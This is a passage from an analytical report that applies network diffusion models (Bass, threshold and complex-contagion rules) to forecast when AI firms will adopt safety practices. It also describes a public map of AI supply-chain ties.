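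The papers on these 1,000-member networks don't report separate peaks for hubs, so the very long leads in assortative networks come only from mean-field equations. If the total peaks earlier than those equations predict, the leads are probably shorter.

### Stronger outside pressure on hubs

Outside influence can also differ between firms. Bertotti and colleagues considered an advertiser who concentrates a fixed budget on hubs. They made p proportional to k^γ, so that each class of firms with the same number of ties, k, receives the same total influence however few members it has, and kept the average p at 0.03. A law that applies only to large developers would put similar pressure on hubs if those developers also have the most ties.

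With at most fifteen ties and gamma = 3/2, adoption peaks after 1.2 years among the hubs and after 3.1 years overall, compared with 2.9 and 4.1 years under equal pressure. The hubs' lead grows from 1.2 years to 1.9. At gamma = 2, overall adoption still peaks at 3.1 years, but adoption among the hubs has no peak.

The peak is missing because p is so large for the hubs. At gamma = 2, a member with one tie has a p of 0.003, while a member with fifteen has a p of 0.71. The hubs adopt so fast on the first day that new adoptions among them can only fall afterwards. Bertotti and colleagues describe the hubs' "anticipation" effect as absent in large networks with gamma between 2 and 3, but the hubs still adopt well before everyone else. Half of the members with fifteen ties have adopted after about ten months.

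A forecaster could record that date instead of a peak, but it depends very little on imitation, because outside influence accounts for more than four-fifths of the pressure on the hubs up to then. Small firms, whose p is close to zero, will adopt almost entirely through imitation. Early compliance by hubs under a law therefore gives hardly any information about when firms outside the law will follow.

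Concentrating outside pressure on hubs can speed up or delay total adoption. For networks where members have up to 100 ties, Bertotti and colleagues find that it brings the peak of total adoption forward from 2.4 to 1.6 years at gamma = 2, but delays it from 4.7 to 5.9 years at gamma = 3. At gamma = 3, the fixed budget leaves members with one tie, who make up most of the population, with about an eightieth of their former outside pressure, p.

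Fibich and Golan proved that when everyone is connected to everyone, spreading the same average p unevenly always slows adoption. For example, without imitation, if all firms have a p of 0.03, 26% have adopted after ten years. If half have 0.06 and the rest have zero, only 23% have, because fewer of the firms under pressure are left to adopt as time passes. Pressure on hubs can overcome this loss because hubs influence more firms. But Bertotti and Modanese found that adoption became remarkably slow when the pressure was aimed at hubs in assortative networks, where hubs mostly influence each other.

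The delay at gamma = 3 comes from the fixed budget. An advertiser has such a budget, but a legislature can pass a law that adds pressure on large developers without taking any away from small firms. The dominance principle, a general result that Fibich and Golan use, covers this case. If some members' p or q rises and nobody's falls, expected adoption is higher at every later date.

### Practices that start with small firms

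New practices can also start with the less-connected members of a network. Bertotti and colleagues became interested in this case through preliminary work on networks of firms in South Tyrol, Italy, and modelled two kinds of hubs. For "follower" hubs, p falls linearly as the number of ties rises and reaches zero for the best-connected members, who can then adopt only by imitation. For "stifler" hubs, p becomes negative above a certain number of ties. The equations don't let anyone abandon the practice, so adoption in these classes stays flat until imitation outweighs their resistance.

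The table compares these cases at gamma = 1 with at most fifteen ties. The totals and the first two hub peaks come from the published results, and the last two hub peaks come from solving the same equations numerically.

| Outside influence | p with one tie | p with fifteen ties | Hubs peak (years) | Total peaks (years) | Hub peak as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 0.030 | 0.030 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 80% |
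| Aimed at hubs | 0.007 | 0.100 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 68% |
| Follower hubs | 0.040 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 84% |
| Stifler hubs | 0.065 | −0.076 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 93% |

Bertotti and colleagues write that follower hubs adopt at about the same time as the edge of the network. In the numerical solution, the hubs lag for the first two years, until about 8% of every class has adopted. Then their many ties take effect and they move ahead, and their adoption peaks 0.8 years before total adoption does. A forecaster who compared the classes after one year would wrongly conclude that the hubs would adopt late.

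Stifler hubs with fifteen ties don't begin to adopt until about 6% of their partners have, which takes more than two and a half years. They remain behind one-tie members for almost six years, and their adoption peaks only half a year before total adoption does. Resistance delays adoption most where hubs are common. At gamma = 1/2, total adoption peaks at 10.5 years with stifler hubs and 5.6 years with follower hubs. At gamma = 2, where hubs are rarer, it peaks at 4.7 and 4.3 years.

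Small firms may start using a practice at irregular times, so Bertotti and colleagues also added random variation to the follower equations. With noise about as large as outside influence, the curve for all firms combined still peaked at 5.0 years, give or take 0.1, but the curves for single classes were much less steady. This makes a short hub lead hard to use, because the forecaster has to find the peak in a noisier single-class curve.

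Stifler hubs lead by only half a year, which would probably pass before anyone could recognize that their adoption had peaked. The 0.8-year lead with follower hubs is only a little better. Non-random ties are less of a problem because hubs still adopt clearly earlier in both the assortative networks and the vendor stars, although the size of the lead is uncertain. Before relying on a lead, a forecaster should check which firms adopt in the first year or two. If small deployers are ahead, the practice is probably spreading from the edge of the network, and the hubs will give little warning.

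## Why an early peak among hubs does not bring early saturation

Watching hubs can help a forecaster date the peak of total adoption, but it is little help in predicting when nearly everyone will have adopted. In the earlier example network, with gamma = 2 and at most fifteen ties per member, total adoption peaks almost two years earlier than in the plain Bass model but reaches 90% almost two years later. The hubs cause the early peak, while members with one tie delay the finish because they have only one partner to copy.

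### What sets the pace at the start and at the end

Dover, Goldenberg and Shapira (2012), in *Network Traces on Penetration*, derived how fast adoption grows at first and how fast it declines at the end. They group non-adopters by how many of their neighbours have adopted. A non-adopter with x neighbours who have adopted does so at a yearly rate of p + bx, where b is the influence of a single tie. In the network Bass equation, b is q/m, the imitation constant divided by the mean number of ties.

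In the early stage, hardly anyone has more than one neighbour who has adopted. Call a non-adopter with exactly one such neighbour "exposed". When an exposed member with k ties adopts, one of those ties leads back to the neighbour it copied, and the other k − 1 ties expose new members. The adopter also leaves the exposed group, so the group grows by k − 2. Exposed members are by definition somebody's neighbours, so on average they have as many ties as the average neighbour, which is m + σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the number of ties. Each exposed member adopts at rate b, and the exposed group therefore grows at a yearly rate of

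b(m + σ²/m − 2)

If imitation is much stronger than outside influence, outside influence lowers this rate by about 3p. In the example, b is 0.19 and the average neighbour has 4.5 ties, so adoption grows at about 0.19 × 2.5 − 0.09, or 0.39 per year. More than half of the 4.5 comes from the variance, which is large only because a few members have many ties.

*A Generalized Bass Model for Product Growth in Networks* (Manshadi and Misra, 2016) supports the k − 2 figure with an exact result for random networks in which everyone has k ties. In these networks, each early adopter adds k − 2 ties through which the product can spread.

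In the final stage, nearly all remaining non-adopters have only adopters for neighbours. Those with k ties adopt at rate bk + p, so their number shrinks in proportion to e^(−(bk+p)t). New adoptions are a sum of such terms, one for each number of ties, and after a while only the slowest-shrinking term matters. Total adoption therefore declines at a yearly rate of

b × (smallest number of ties) + p

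In the example this is 0.19 + 0.03, or 0.22 per year. In the plain Bass model, new adoptions grow at q − p, or 0.37, and decline at q + p, or 0.43.

Larger hubs can slow the final stage of adoption. If the most connected members have 100 ties instead of 15, the growth rate rises from 0.39 to about 2.1 per year, while the rate of decline falls from 0.22 to 0.16. The decline slows because the mean number of ties rises to 3.2 and the model divides imitation by that mean, which weakens each tie. If real ties keep their strength when hubs get larger, larger hubs will not slow the final stage.

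### Thirteen years to saturation

The whole curve for the example network follows from S, the accumulated pressure per tie. When gamma is 2, S obeys a single equation:

dS/dt = (q/m)(1 − e^(−pt)R(S))

R(S) = (e^(−S) + e^(−2S)/2 + … + e^(−15S)/15)/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15)

The product e^(−pt)R(S) is the share of neighbours who have not adopted. A spreadsheet can solve the equation in small steps from S = 0. The adopted share among members with k ties is then 1 − e^(−pt−kS).

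With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the rate of new adoption peaks after about 2.6 years among members with fifteen ties and 4.1 years across the whole population. These times are close to those Bertotti and colleagues published for this network. When the overall rate peaks, 32% of the population has adopted, compared with 46% at the peak in the plain Bass model.

| Years | Adopted, plain Bass | Adopted, example network |
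|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 35% | 42% |
| 8 | 68% | 69% |
| 10 | 84% | 80% |
| 12 | 92% | 87% |

Adoption in the network stays ahead of the plain model for about eight and a half years and then falls behind. The network reaches 90% adoption after 13.1 years, about five times as long as its hubs take to peak, while the plain model reaches 90% after 11.3 years.

Members with fifteen ties reach 90% adoption after 4.2 years, when about a third of the population has adopted. Members with one tie take 14.9 years. When adoption across the whole population reaches 90%, 94% of the non-adopters have one tie. So when a forecaster sees that nearly all hubs follow a safety practice, about two-thirds of all firms may still not follow it.

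The slow decline also distorts estimates of how many adopters are still to come. Late in the process, this number is roughly the current rate of new adoptions per year divided by the rate of decline. Dover and colleagues point out that a forecaster who fits the plain Bass model to the growth stage will overestimate the rate of decline. In the example, the forecaster would expect a rate of about 0.51 instead of 0.22, and would miss more than half of the remaining adopters.

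### Evidence from real adoption curves

Dover and colleagues tested whether real adoption curves have this lopsided shape. They collected 17 data sets, including sales of a music CD, signatures on petitions, searches for films and membership of groups on Friendster, an early online social network. For each, they divided the share of adopters who came after the peak by the share who came before it. A symmetric curve has a ratio of 1, and the example network's curve has a ratio of about 2.1.

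In the nine cases that the method identified as scale-free, all of them Friendster groups, the ratio ran from 1.8 to 5.25. In the four cases that it identified as having fairly similar numbers of ties per person, the ratio ran from 1.0 to 1.4. According to the abstract, up to 75% of adopters joined after the peak, which corresponds to a ratio of 3, but five of the nine scale-free groups had higher ratios. The highest, 5.25, means that 84% joined after the peak.

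But a long tail does not prove that a network has hubs. The most lopsided curve, with a ratio of 7.5, came from a petition whose best-fitting network had no heavy tail of hubs. Dover and colleagues also acknowledge that other models could fit the same curves, such as models in which people differ in how readily they adopt.

A stronger test compares the network inferred from a curve with the real one. The researchers knew the ties between users in eight Friendster groups and when each user joined. Their method identified the correct type of network for all eight groups using only the joining dates.

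The method was less accurate in estimating how many ties the least-connected members have, which matters most for saturation. The paper reports errors of 5% to 15% in all cases but one, but its table of results shows larger differences. For one group, the smallest number of ties was 16 when estimated from the adoption curve and 8 in the actual network. For another, it was 7 and 4. Real networks have no sharp minimum, so the researchers used the point where the distribution of ties turns downward. An error of that size in the smallest number of ties could change the estimated rate of decline by almost a factor of two.

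Dover and colleagues then made forecasts from when 15% of eventual adopters had joined. Across 20 cases, they compared their network model with the plain Bass model and two others: the gamma/shifted Gompertz model, in which people can differ in when they are ready to buy, and the nonuniform influence model, in which the strength of imitation can vary.

| Model | Average error in the final number of adopters |
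|---|---|
| Network model | 34.4% |
| Nonuniform influence | 50.0% |
| Gamma/shifted Gompertz | 91.9% |
| Plain Bass | 99.5% |

The network model is clearly the best of the four, but its average error of a third is still large for predicting when 90% will have adopted. The cases were also favorable. The researchers had looked for data with one dominant peak, at least 50 points in time and several thousand adopters, so failed products were largely missing. A few dozen AI developers are too few to produce such a curve, but there might be enough deployers.

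The slow finish also appears in simulations, which don't have these selection problems. Manshadi and Misra compared three random networks with an average of five ties per member. Every member had five ties in the first network, while the number of ties varied in the second and varied more in the third. Adoption started at about the same pace in all three, but it slowed more towards the end in networks with less equal ties. In the first network, the second half of the population adopted faster than the first half, so the slow finish comes from unequal numbers of ties.

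*Diffusion in Random Networks* (2018) calculates exactly how long adoption takes to reach any level on large random networks. Its numerical results suggest that more variance in the number of ties speeds up adoption unless the target is very high, such as 90%. The longer journal version adds that the mean and variance of the number of ties are not enough to determine the timing. A forecaster can therefore estimate early growth from these two numbers, but needs to know more about the least-connected members to estimate saturation.

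### Why a fixed multiple of the hub peak fails

The ratio of saturation time to hub-peak time varies, so a forecaster can't predict saturation by always multiplying the time of the hub peak by five. The table shows how the ratio changes in the mean-field model when outside influence or the smallest number of ties changes. In every row, gamma is 2, q is 0.4 and the hubs are the members with fifteen ties.

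| Ties per member | p | Hubs peak (years) | Total peaks (years) | 90% adopted (years) | 90% date divided by hub peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 to 15 | 0.03 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 to 15 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| 2 to 15 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Raising p from 0.01 to 0.06 halves the time to the hub peak but cuts the time to saturation by only a third. Near the end, the same increase raises the adoption rate of members with one tie by only 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.25 per year.

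When every member has at least two ties, the ratio falls to 3.5, mostly because the hubs peak later. The average member now has 4.0 ties, so a hub with fifteen has 3.8 times the average instead of 7.1 times. The time of saturation hardly changes, because the model spreads the same total imitation over more ties and the least-connected members still adopt at a rate of only 0.23 per year. If each tie kept its earlier strength, that rate would be 0.41.

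If adoption among hubs peaks after 2.6 years, saturation could therefore come after nine years or fifteen, depending on two quantities that cannot be inferred from the date of the hub peak.

### Isolated pairs

Even thirteen years may be too early for the example network. The mean-field equation lets a firm's own adoption influence it through its partners, and it ignores that some one-tie members are tied only to each other. Under random mixing, 30% of one-tie members, or 19% of the population, are in such isolated pairs.

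The method of Miller and colleagues, which follows the chance that each tie has not yet passed anything on, avoids both errors. With outside influence added, it changes the equation for S to

dS/dt = (q/m)(1 − e^(−pt)e^(2S)R(S))

One factor of e^S excludes the partner's tie back to the firm, and the other limits the calculation to ties that have not yet led to adoption. Fibich and Warman (*Explicit solutions of the SI and Bass models*, 2024) proved that an equation of this kind is exact for large networks in which every pair of members has the same small chance of a tie. The equation's curve was indistinguishable from the average of 100 simulations with 2,000 members each.

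For the example network, the corrected equation puts the hub peak at 2.8 years and the total peak at 4.6, so both move by less than half a year, but saturation moves from 13.1 years to about 20.8. The mean-field model could therefore seem fairly accurate when checked only against observed peaks and still be wrong about saturation by almost eight years.

Isolated pairs cause most of this delay. Until one member of a pair adopts, neither has an adopter to copy, so the share of pairs with no adopter falls at a rate of only 2p, or 0.06 per year. If p were 0.01, isolated pairs alone would keep total adoption below 90% until about year 35. Weak outside influence therefore delays saturation much more than the mean-field table suggests. If every member has at least two ties, there are no isolated pairs, and the corrected equation gives 14.6 years, only about two years more than the mean-field equation.

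In *Universal Bounds for Spreading on Networks*, Fibich and Levin (2023) considered all networks in which every member has the same p and the same total imitation q, regardless of how many ties that imitation comes through. They proved that adoption on these networks is never faster than in the plain Bass model and never slower than in a population of isolated pairs. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, adoption among the pairs peaks earlier than in the plain model but takes 39.7 years to reach 90%, the longest possible for any of these networks.

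Isolated pairs are probably rarer among AI deployers than random mixing implies, because a small deployer's only tie is likely to be with a vendor, which usually has other customers. For such deployers, the mean-field estimate may be more accurate, as long as the vendor adopts.

### Firms with no ties

Every deployer in the example network has at least one tie, but in practice some may have no partner who could pass on a safety practice. A hospital that runs a free model on its own computers might be one. Such firms cannot adopt by imitation, so the share of them that has adopted by year t is 1 − e^(−pt). With p = 0.03, that share takes 77 years to reach 90%.

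Even a small group of deployers with no ties can delay saturation for the whole population. If 10% of deployers have no ties and the rest follow the mean-field curve for the example network, total adoption reaches 90% after 16.8 years instead of 13.1. If 25% have no ties, it takes about 31 years. Adoption among the hubs peaks after 2.6 years in both cases, because nothing has changed for them or their partners.

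When most members have no ties, the adoption curve loses its S-shape. In an example from Fibich and Warman, q is fifty times as large as p, but the average member has only half a tie. About 60% of members therefore have no ties, and most adoption comes from outside influence. New adoptions are highest at the start and then fall, even though members with a neighbour respond strongly when it adopts. With an average of three ties, 94% of members belong to one large connected group, and the S-shape returns.

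A regulator or industry body that wants early saturation may therefore do better to approach poorly connected firms directly than to persuade the hubs, which will adopt early anyway. The journal version of *Diffusion in Random Networks* gives some support for this. It studies which members of a population a company should persuade first if it can start with only a limited share of them. The cheapest way to reach any adoption level is to start with the members who have the fewest ties, and in some cases the fastest way is to start with a mix of poorly and well-connected members.

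## How firms decide: counting adopters or weighing their share

Whether hubs adopt earlier than other firms depends on how firms respond to the adopters they know. In the network Bass equation, every adopting partner adds the same amount to a firm's yearly rate of adoption, and partners that haven't adopted have no effect. If a firm has fifteen partners and three of them run safety tests, it is under three times as much pressure as a firm whose only partner runs them. But managers might instead respond to the share of their partners that run the tests, which is a fifth for the first firm and all for the second. The second firm would then be under more pressure, and hubs might lose their lead or even adopt late.

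### The same network under different rules

Under the counting rule, a firm with k ties adopts at the network Bass rate of p + k(q/m)A, where A is the share of its neighbours that have adopted. Under the share rule, the firm responds only to A, and the rate is p + qA. With random mixing, A is the same for every firm, so under the share rule firms with one tie and firms with fifteen follow the same curve, and hubs do not adopt earlier than other firms. A then equals F, the adopted share of the whole population, and the equations reduce to the plain Bass model.

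This is a mean-field result, and it changes a little when each tie is followed separately, using the method of Miller and colleagues. Hubs then adopt somewhat sooner, because a firm with one tie has to wait for one partner, while a hub is unlikely to have only slow partners. In the example network (gamma = 2, at most fifteen ties, p = 0.03, q = 0.4), half of the fifteen-tie firms have adopted after about 7.6 years, and half of the one-tie firms after about 9.6. But new adoptions peak after roughly six and a half years in both groups, so the hubs' peak still can't be used as an early warning of the total peak.

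Firms may also ignore adopters until a certain number or share of their partners, called a threshold, have adopted. If 5% of firms have adopted and ties are random, a firm with 200 ties has about ten adopting partners, while a firm with four ties most likely has none. With a threshold of two adopters, over 99% of the 200-tie firms meet it, compared with 1.4% of the four-tie firms (1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³).

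If the threshold is instead 25% of partners, a firm with 200 partners needs fifty adopters among them, and almost no such firm has that many. A firm with four partners needs only one, and 18.5% of such firms have at least one. The table shows the same example at higher levels of adoption.

| Partners that have adopted | 4 ties, needs two adopters | 200 ties, needs two adopters | 4 ties, needs 25% | 200 ties, needs 25% |
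|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | over 99% | 18.5% | almost none |
| 10% | 5% | over 99% | 34% | almost none |
| 20% | 18% | over 99% | 59% | 5% |
| 30% | 35% | over 99% | 76% | 95% |

Small firms can pass a 25% threshold early by luck, because one adopter among four partners is enough. Luck averages out for a hub with 200 partners, so hubs don't adopt until adoption among their partners approaches 25%, and then nearly all of them pass the threshold at about the same time. A forecaster who waited for the hubs would get the signal after many small firms had already adopted.

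The hubs' delay also requires firms to have similar thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the chance that a firm's threshold lies below the share of its partners that have adopted equals that share. That share averages A for firms of every degree, so hubs are again as likely to adopt as other firms.

Jackson and Yariv (2005), in *Diffusion on Social Networks*, cover all these cases with one formula. A firm with d ties adopts when

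(v/c) × d^β × (share of neighbours that have adopted) ≥ 1

Here v is the firm's benefit from the practice and c is its cost. When β is 1, the firm counts the neighbours that have adopted. When β is 0, only the share of neighbours that have adopted matters, so a firm whose benefit is twice its cost adopts once half of its neighbours have. When β is negative, firms with more ties are harder to persuade at any given share.

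In one of the paper's examples, v/c is spread evenly between 0 and 5. Once 40% of a firm's neighbours have adopted, the formula puts adoption at 50% if β is 0, however many ties the firm has. If β is 1, adoption is 50% among firms with one tie and 97% among firms with fifteen. A forecaster who wants to use hubs therefore has to estimate both β and gamma, and an estimate of gamma gives no information about β.

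Adoption can also fail in this model, which can't happen in the Bass model as long as p is positive. With β at 0 in the same example, adoption dies out unless at least 28% of firms start with the practice. Above that tipping point it grows, but only to 72%. Jackson and Yariv include no continuing outside influence and let the initial adopters drop the practice if it isn't worthwhile. A law that keeps adding adopters could push a population past the tipping point, but a brief publicity campaign might not.

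### What Cyworld's hubs did

In a study published in 2009, marketing researchers tested whether hubs adopt early. They used data from Cyworld, a South Korean social network, that recorded members' ties and the dates when members adopted free web items. They defined hubs as members whose numbers of incoming and outgoing ties were both more than three standard deviations above the average, and they compared adoption of 60 items.

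The hubs did adopt sooner. When a hub adopted an item, an average of 1.68 of its neighbours had already done so, compared with 0.61 for other members. The researchers concluded that hubs are in a sense less innovative, since they adopt only after more of their neighbours have. They still adopt earlier because they have so many ties that they reach that number sooner.

These figures fit the counting rule better than the share rule. Hubs had 2.75 times as many adopting neighbours as other members did, but probably far more than 2.75 times as many ties, so a smaller share of their neighbours had probably adopted by the time they did. If all members had the same share threshold, that share would have been similar for hubs and other members.

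The evidence that hubs need more persuasion is weaker. Under the counting rule, hubs would have more adopting neighbours when they adopt even if every tie influenced everyone equally. In the example network, a fifteen-tie member has about three adopting neighbours after 2.5 years, while a one-tie member can never have more than one. The average of 0.61 also means that many ordinary members adopted before any of their neighbours, so they must have found the items some other way.

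The researchers also used hubs to forecast which items would succeed. Early adoptions by a sample of 280 hubs gave the right answer for 70% of items, compared with 56.7% for a sample of non-hubs. That is a difference of eight items out of 60, which could be due to chance. The forecasts also covered only whether an item would succeed, not when, so they would be of little help to a forecaster who needs the date when 90% of deployers will run safety tests.

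Innovator hubs, which adopt early, mainly affected how fast an item spread, while follower hubs, which adopt later, mainly affected how many people eventually adopted it. These hubs are real members sorted by their behaviour, unlike the follower hubs in the equations of Bertotti and colleagues. The researchers' explanation is that most people don't trust innovators, so a more cautious hub's example persuades more people. If AI firms behave the same way, a forecaster should treat adoption by the first hubs as a sign of how fast a practice will spread, and wait for the cautious hubs before estimating how many firms will eventually adopt it.

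Two features of the Cyworld data make it unreliable for forecasting the adoption of AI safety practices. The items were free, so members had little reason to wait until most of their friends had them. The researchers also chose popular items, which leaves out cases where a few hubs adopt something and everyone else ignores it.

### Thresholds and repeated exposure

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, questioned whether well-connected people matter as much as marketers believe. They simulated populations of 10,000 in which each person adopts once a set share of the people who influence them has adopted. They started each simulation with one randomly chosen adopter and measured how far adoption spread. They defined influentials as the 10% of people who influence the most others.

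With an average threshold of 18%, one adopter is enough to persuade someone influenced by five people, but not someone influenced by six. People who influence many others are also influenced by many, so they are harder to persuade. When people influenced 5.75 others on average, early adopters were less influential than average. When the average was only 1.5, nearly everyone was easy to persuade and early adopters were more influential than average, but they still fell short of the top 10%.

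Starting with an influential person usually made little difference to how far adoption spread. When the average person influenced three others, an influential person reached about twice as many people directly but caused barely more adoption overall. Watts and Dodds concluded that large waves of adoption mostly come from easily influenced people persuading other easily influenced people.

When they replaced the threshold with a contagion rule, in which each contact with an adopter is a separate chance to adopt, early adopters were more influential than average at every network density tested. In sparse networks where a few people had extremely many ties, those people dominated the first two rounds of adoption. The threshold and contagion results came from the same kinds of network, so a map of who works with whom isn't enough to predict whether hubs will adopt first.

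The threshold simulations include no outside influence after the first adopter, so adoption often stops after a few steps. Laws and publicity continue to reach AI firms, which makes total failure less likely. But they would not remove the hubs' delay, because a firm with 200 partners still needs 50 of them to adopt to reach a 25% threshold.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) studied practices that people adopt only after at least two different contacts have, which they call complex contagions. They suggest that people might need more than one source because a practice may be useful only when others also use it, reports of its value may not be credible until several people confirm them, and early adopters may look odd until there are more of them. They also mention shared emotion in crowds, which probably matters less when a company's risk committee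 decides.

News can pass between two clusters of firms through a single tie, but a practice that firms adopt only after two of their contacts have adopted it needs several ties between the clusters. Centola and Macy tested this on a scale-free network of 40,000 members (gamma = 2.3), where members' contacts tended to know each other. Replacing about one tie in a thousand with a random one was enough to stop such a practice almost entirely. On a regular grid, stopping it took replacing about one in ten.

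They also argue that a well-connected manager will hear about an innovation sooner than an isolated one but adopt it later, because more of the manager's contacts haven't adopted it. This argument is plausible and relies on the share rule, but they didn't test it in their scale-free simulation, where everyone needed the same number of adopters, which favours hubs.

A threshold of two adopters would greatly delay saturation. In the example network, 63% of members have only one tie, so they could never meet the threshold. They would adopt only through outside influence, at 3% per year, and total adoption would take more than sixty years to reach 90% even if everyone else adopted on the first day. The hubs would adopt long before most other members, so their adoption would not mean that the rest were about to follow.

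Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) replied in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that real people often adopt after seeing a single adopter. In the field studies they reviewed, each adopter beyond the first raised the adoption rate by less than a factor of five. In their model, people with one adopting contact therefore had a small chance of adopting. In simulations with 1,000 members, random ties sped up adoption once that chance exceeded 0.74% per step. Random ties also sped up adoption in hundreds of real social networks.

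Rare exceptions to a threshold can also speed up saturation. If one-tie firms whose partner has adopted do so themselves at an extra 5% per year, despite their usual threshold of two, the minimum time to 90% adoption in the example network falls from more than 60 years to about 23. But Eckles and colleagues set the threshold as a fixed number of adopters, and hubs adopt early under that rule anyway. They answer the claim that random ties block adoption, but they don't show whether hubs lag when firms respond to the share of their partners that have adopted.

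### Why the plain Bass model can be the fastest or the slower case

Fibich and Levin prove that the plain Bass model is an upper limit on adoption, yet adoption in the example network stays above that model's forecast for about eight and a half years. The two results are compatible because they are based on different rules for how firms decide to adopt.

The proof gives every member the same total imitation q, so a firm with fifteen ties feels q/15 through each, and a firm with one tie feels all of q through it. Under this share rule, the pressure on a firm never exceeds q, however many partners it has, and extra ties only make it less dependent on any single partner.

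In the network Bass equation, the total pressure on a member with k ties is instead kq/m. With q at 0.4, the pressure is 0.19 per year on a member with one tie and 2.85 on a hub with fifteen. The pressure on the hub is seven times the limit in the proof, so the bound doesn't apply.

Fibich and Levin also extend the bound to members with different totals, as long as none exceeds the q in the plain model. For the example network, that q would have to be 2.85, and the plain model would then peak after 1.6 years and reach 90% after 2.4. The network is slower than that, but the bound is too far from the actual curve to be useful to a forecaster.

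Their bounds are more useful if firms follow the share rule, because the bounds then hold for each firm's chance of adopting as well as for the total. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the plain model reaches half adoption after about 6.3 years, and a population of isolated pairs reaches it after about 12.8. Under the share rule, the date by which any given firm has a 50% chance of having adopted must lie between the two, no matter how well connected the firm is. Under the counting rule, half of the firms with fifteen ties adopt in less than three years. If half of the hubs in a real population adopt that early, and the estimates of p and q are right, the hubs are not following the share rule with the same p and q as everyone else.

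Faster adoption on scale-free networks therefore follows from the assumption that a firm with ten times as many partners feels ten times as much pressure to adopt. This may be true for the spread of news, but it is less plausible for a decision that needs a budget, since a company with 200 partners is unlikely to be fifty times as responsive as one with four.

### Free tests, costly practices and contract terms

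A free evaluation suite probably comes closest to the counting rule. An engineer who hears about it from one partner can download it right away, and other partners not using it is no reason to refuse. Firms with many partners should hear about it and try it first, as on Cyworld. But running the suite before every release takes staff time and may delay products, so regular use could follow a different rule from the first download. Hubs might download the suite earlier than other firms but start using it regularly no earlier.

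Where a firm's recommendations come from may matter as well as how many it receives. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) describes research in which people's decisions to join an online platform depended more on how many separate groups their adopting contacts formed than on how many such contacts they had. If the same is true of firms, ten partners that all took the suite from one vendor may count as little more than one recommendation. A hub whose partners are all connected to each other would then have a smaller lead than its number of ties suggests.

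For a costly practice, such as hiring outside auditors or holding back a product until it passes a test, the share of adopters is likely to matter more than their number. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) also treats reinforcement from several contacts as most relevant to behaviour with substantial costs or risks. A firm that pays for audits has higher costs than competitors that don't, so each competitor without audits gives it a reason to wait. Large firms would then respond slowly to peer pressure, although they may adopt early for other reasons. In Jackson and Yariv's formula, a firm with a larger safety budget or more to lose from a scandal has a higher v/c, which lowers the share of adopters it needs.

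Some evidence on businesses supports threshold rules. Watts and Dodds cite an analysis by the economist Peyton Young, which found that only threshold rules could account for the adoption curves of hybrid corn on American farms. Farmers spent their own money on an unfamiliar seed, so buying it resembles adopting a costly safety practice more than a free download does. But a total adoption curve doesn't show whether well-connected farmers adopted first, which a forecaster needs to know about hubs.

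*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates firms that adopt digital tools after seeing them succeed elsewhere. When firms observed 20 others, the median firm adopted after seeing about nine successful adopters (45%), and when they observed 50, it adopted after seeing about 25 (50%). The number needed grew almost in proportion to the number of ties, so a hub in such a population would have hardly any advantage. This result follows from the rule that the modellers gave the firms, so it illustrates the share rule but does not show that real firms use it.

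People sometimes adopt a costly product after seeing only a few examples. Fibich and Levin cite studies of solar panels in which the key predictor of a new installation was a neighbour who already had one. Solar panels are expensive, but they are visible from the street and their savings appear on the electricity bill. A safety audit has neither advantage, since outsiders can rarely see what it found and its main benefit, preventing accidents, is hard to observe.

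One partner with enough bargaining power can impose a practice by contract. Centola and Macy allow that a practice that normally requires several adopters can still spread outward from a hub if the hub can compel its partners to adopt. Suppose a large hospital chain buys AI tools only from firms that run a certain test suite. Its suppliers must run the suite or lose the chain as a customer, whatever their other customers do. The chain's own adoption would then be a good early sign that its suppliers will adopt. The delay would depend on when their contracts come up for renewal, so the values of p and q from consumer products would not help estimate it.

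Requirements can also reach hubs first. If 5% of customers insist on a test, a vendor with 200 customers almost certainly has at least one that insists, while a vendor with four has an 18.5% chance. Four-tie firms with a threshold of 25% have the same chance of adopting, because a single partner is enough in both cases. Forecasters therefore can't distinguish a contract requirement from a share threshold using data on small firms, but they can using data on hubs, since nearly all hubs would have adopted under a requirement and almost none under a threshold.

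To find out which rule applies, a forecaster could record how many of each firm's partners had adopted before it did, and what share of all its partners they made up. Similar shares among large and small firms would point to a share threshold. The forecaster would need adoption dates for both the firms and their partners, and would have to allow for firms that adopted because of the same law or scandal. The records should also include hubs that haven't adopted. If forty of a hub's 200 partners have adopted and the hub still runs no tests, that is strong evidence that a few examples are not enough.

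## Vendor and integrator ties among AI organizations

To count how many of a firm's partners have adopted a practice, a forecaster needs a list of the partners. The best public source for the AI industry is probably *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Cen, Gailmard and colleagues searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for relationships between organizations that develop, supply, finance, regulate or use AI, and found about 9,700 organizations. Whether a safety practice would spread along these business ties depends on the type of tie and which side influences the other.

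### A map of the AI supply chain

Cen and colleagues started from 36 "seed" organizations that they chose as major model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Mistral AI, NVIDIA and Snowflake. For each seed and each month, they ran Google searches that combined its name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". This produced over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then processed each document twice to extract the relationships, including each tie's type and direction and whether it was established or only proposed.

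In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 were correct, four could not be verified, and one was wrongly marked as proposed. The check did not cover the direction of the ties, which matters a great deal for influence.

Partnerships, provisions and investments are the most common ties. In a provision, one organization supplies another with something such as a model, chips or cloud services. One-sided dependencies, where a firm builds on another's product without any described agreement, are the next most common. The map also includes integrators. For example, IBM has put OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use to serve clients, and Google Cloud offers Accenture, Deloitte and other consultancies early access to unreleased models.

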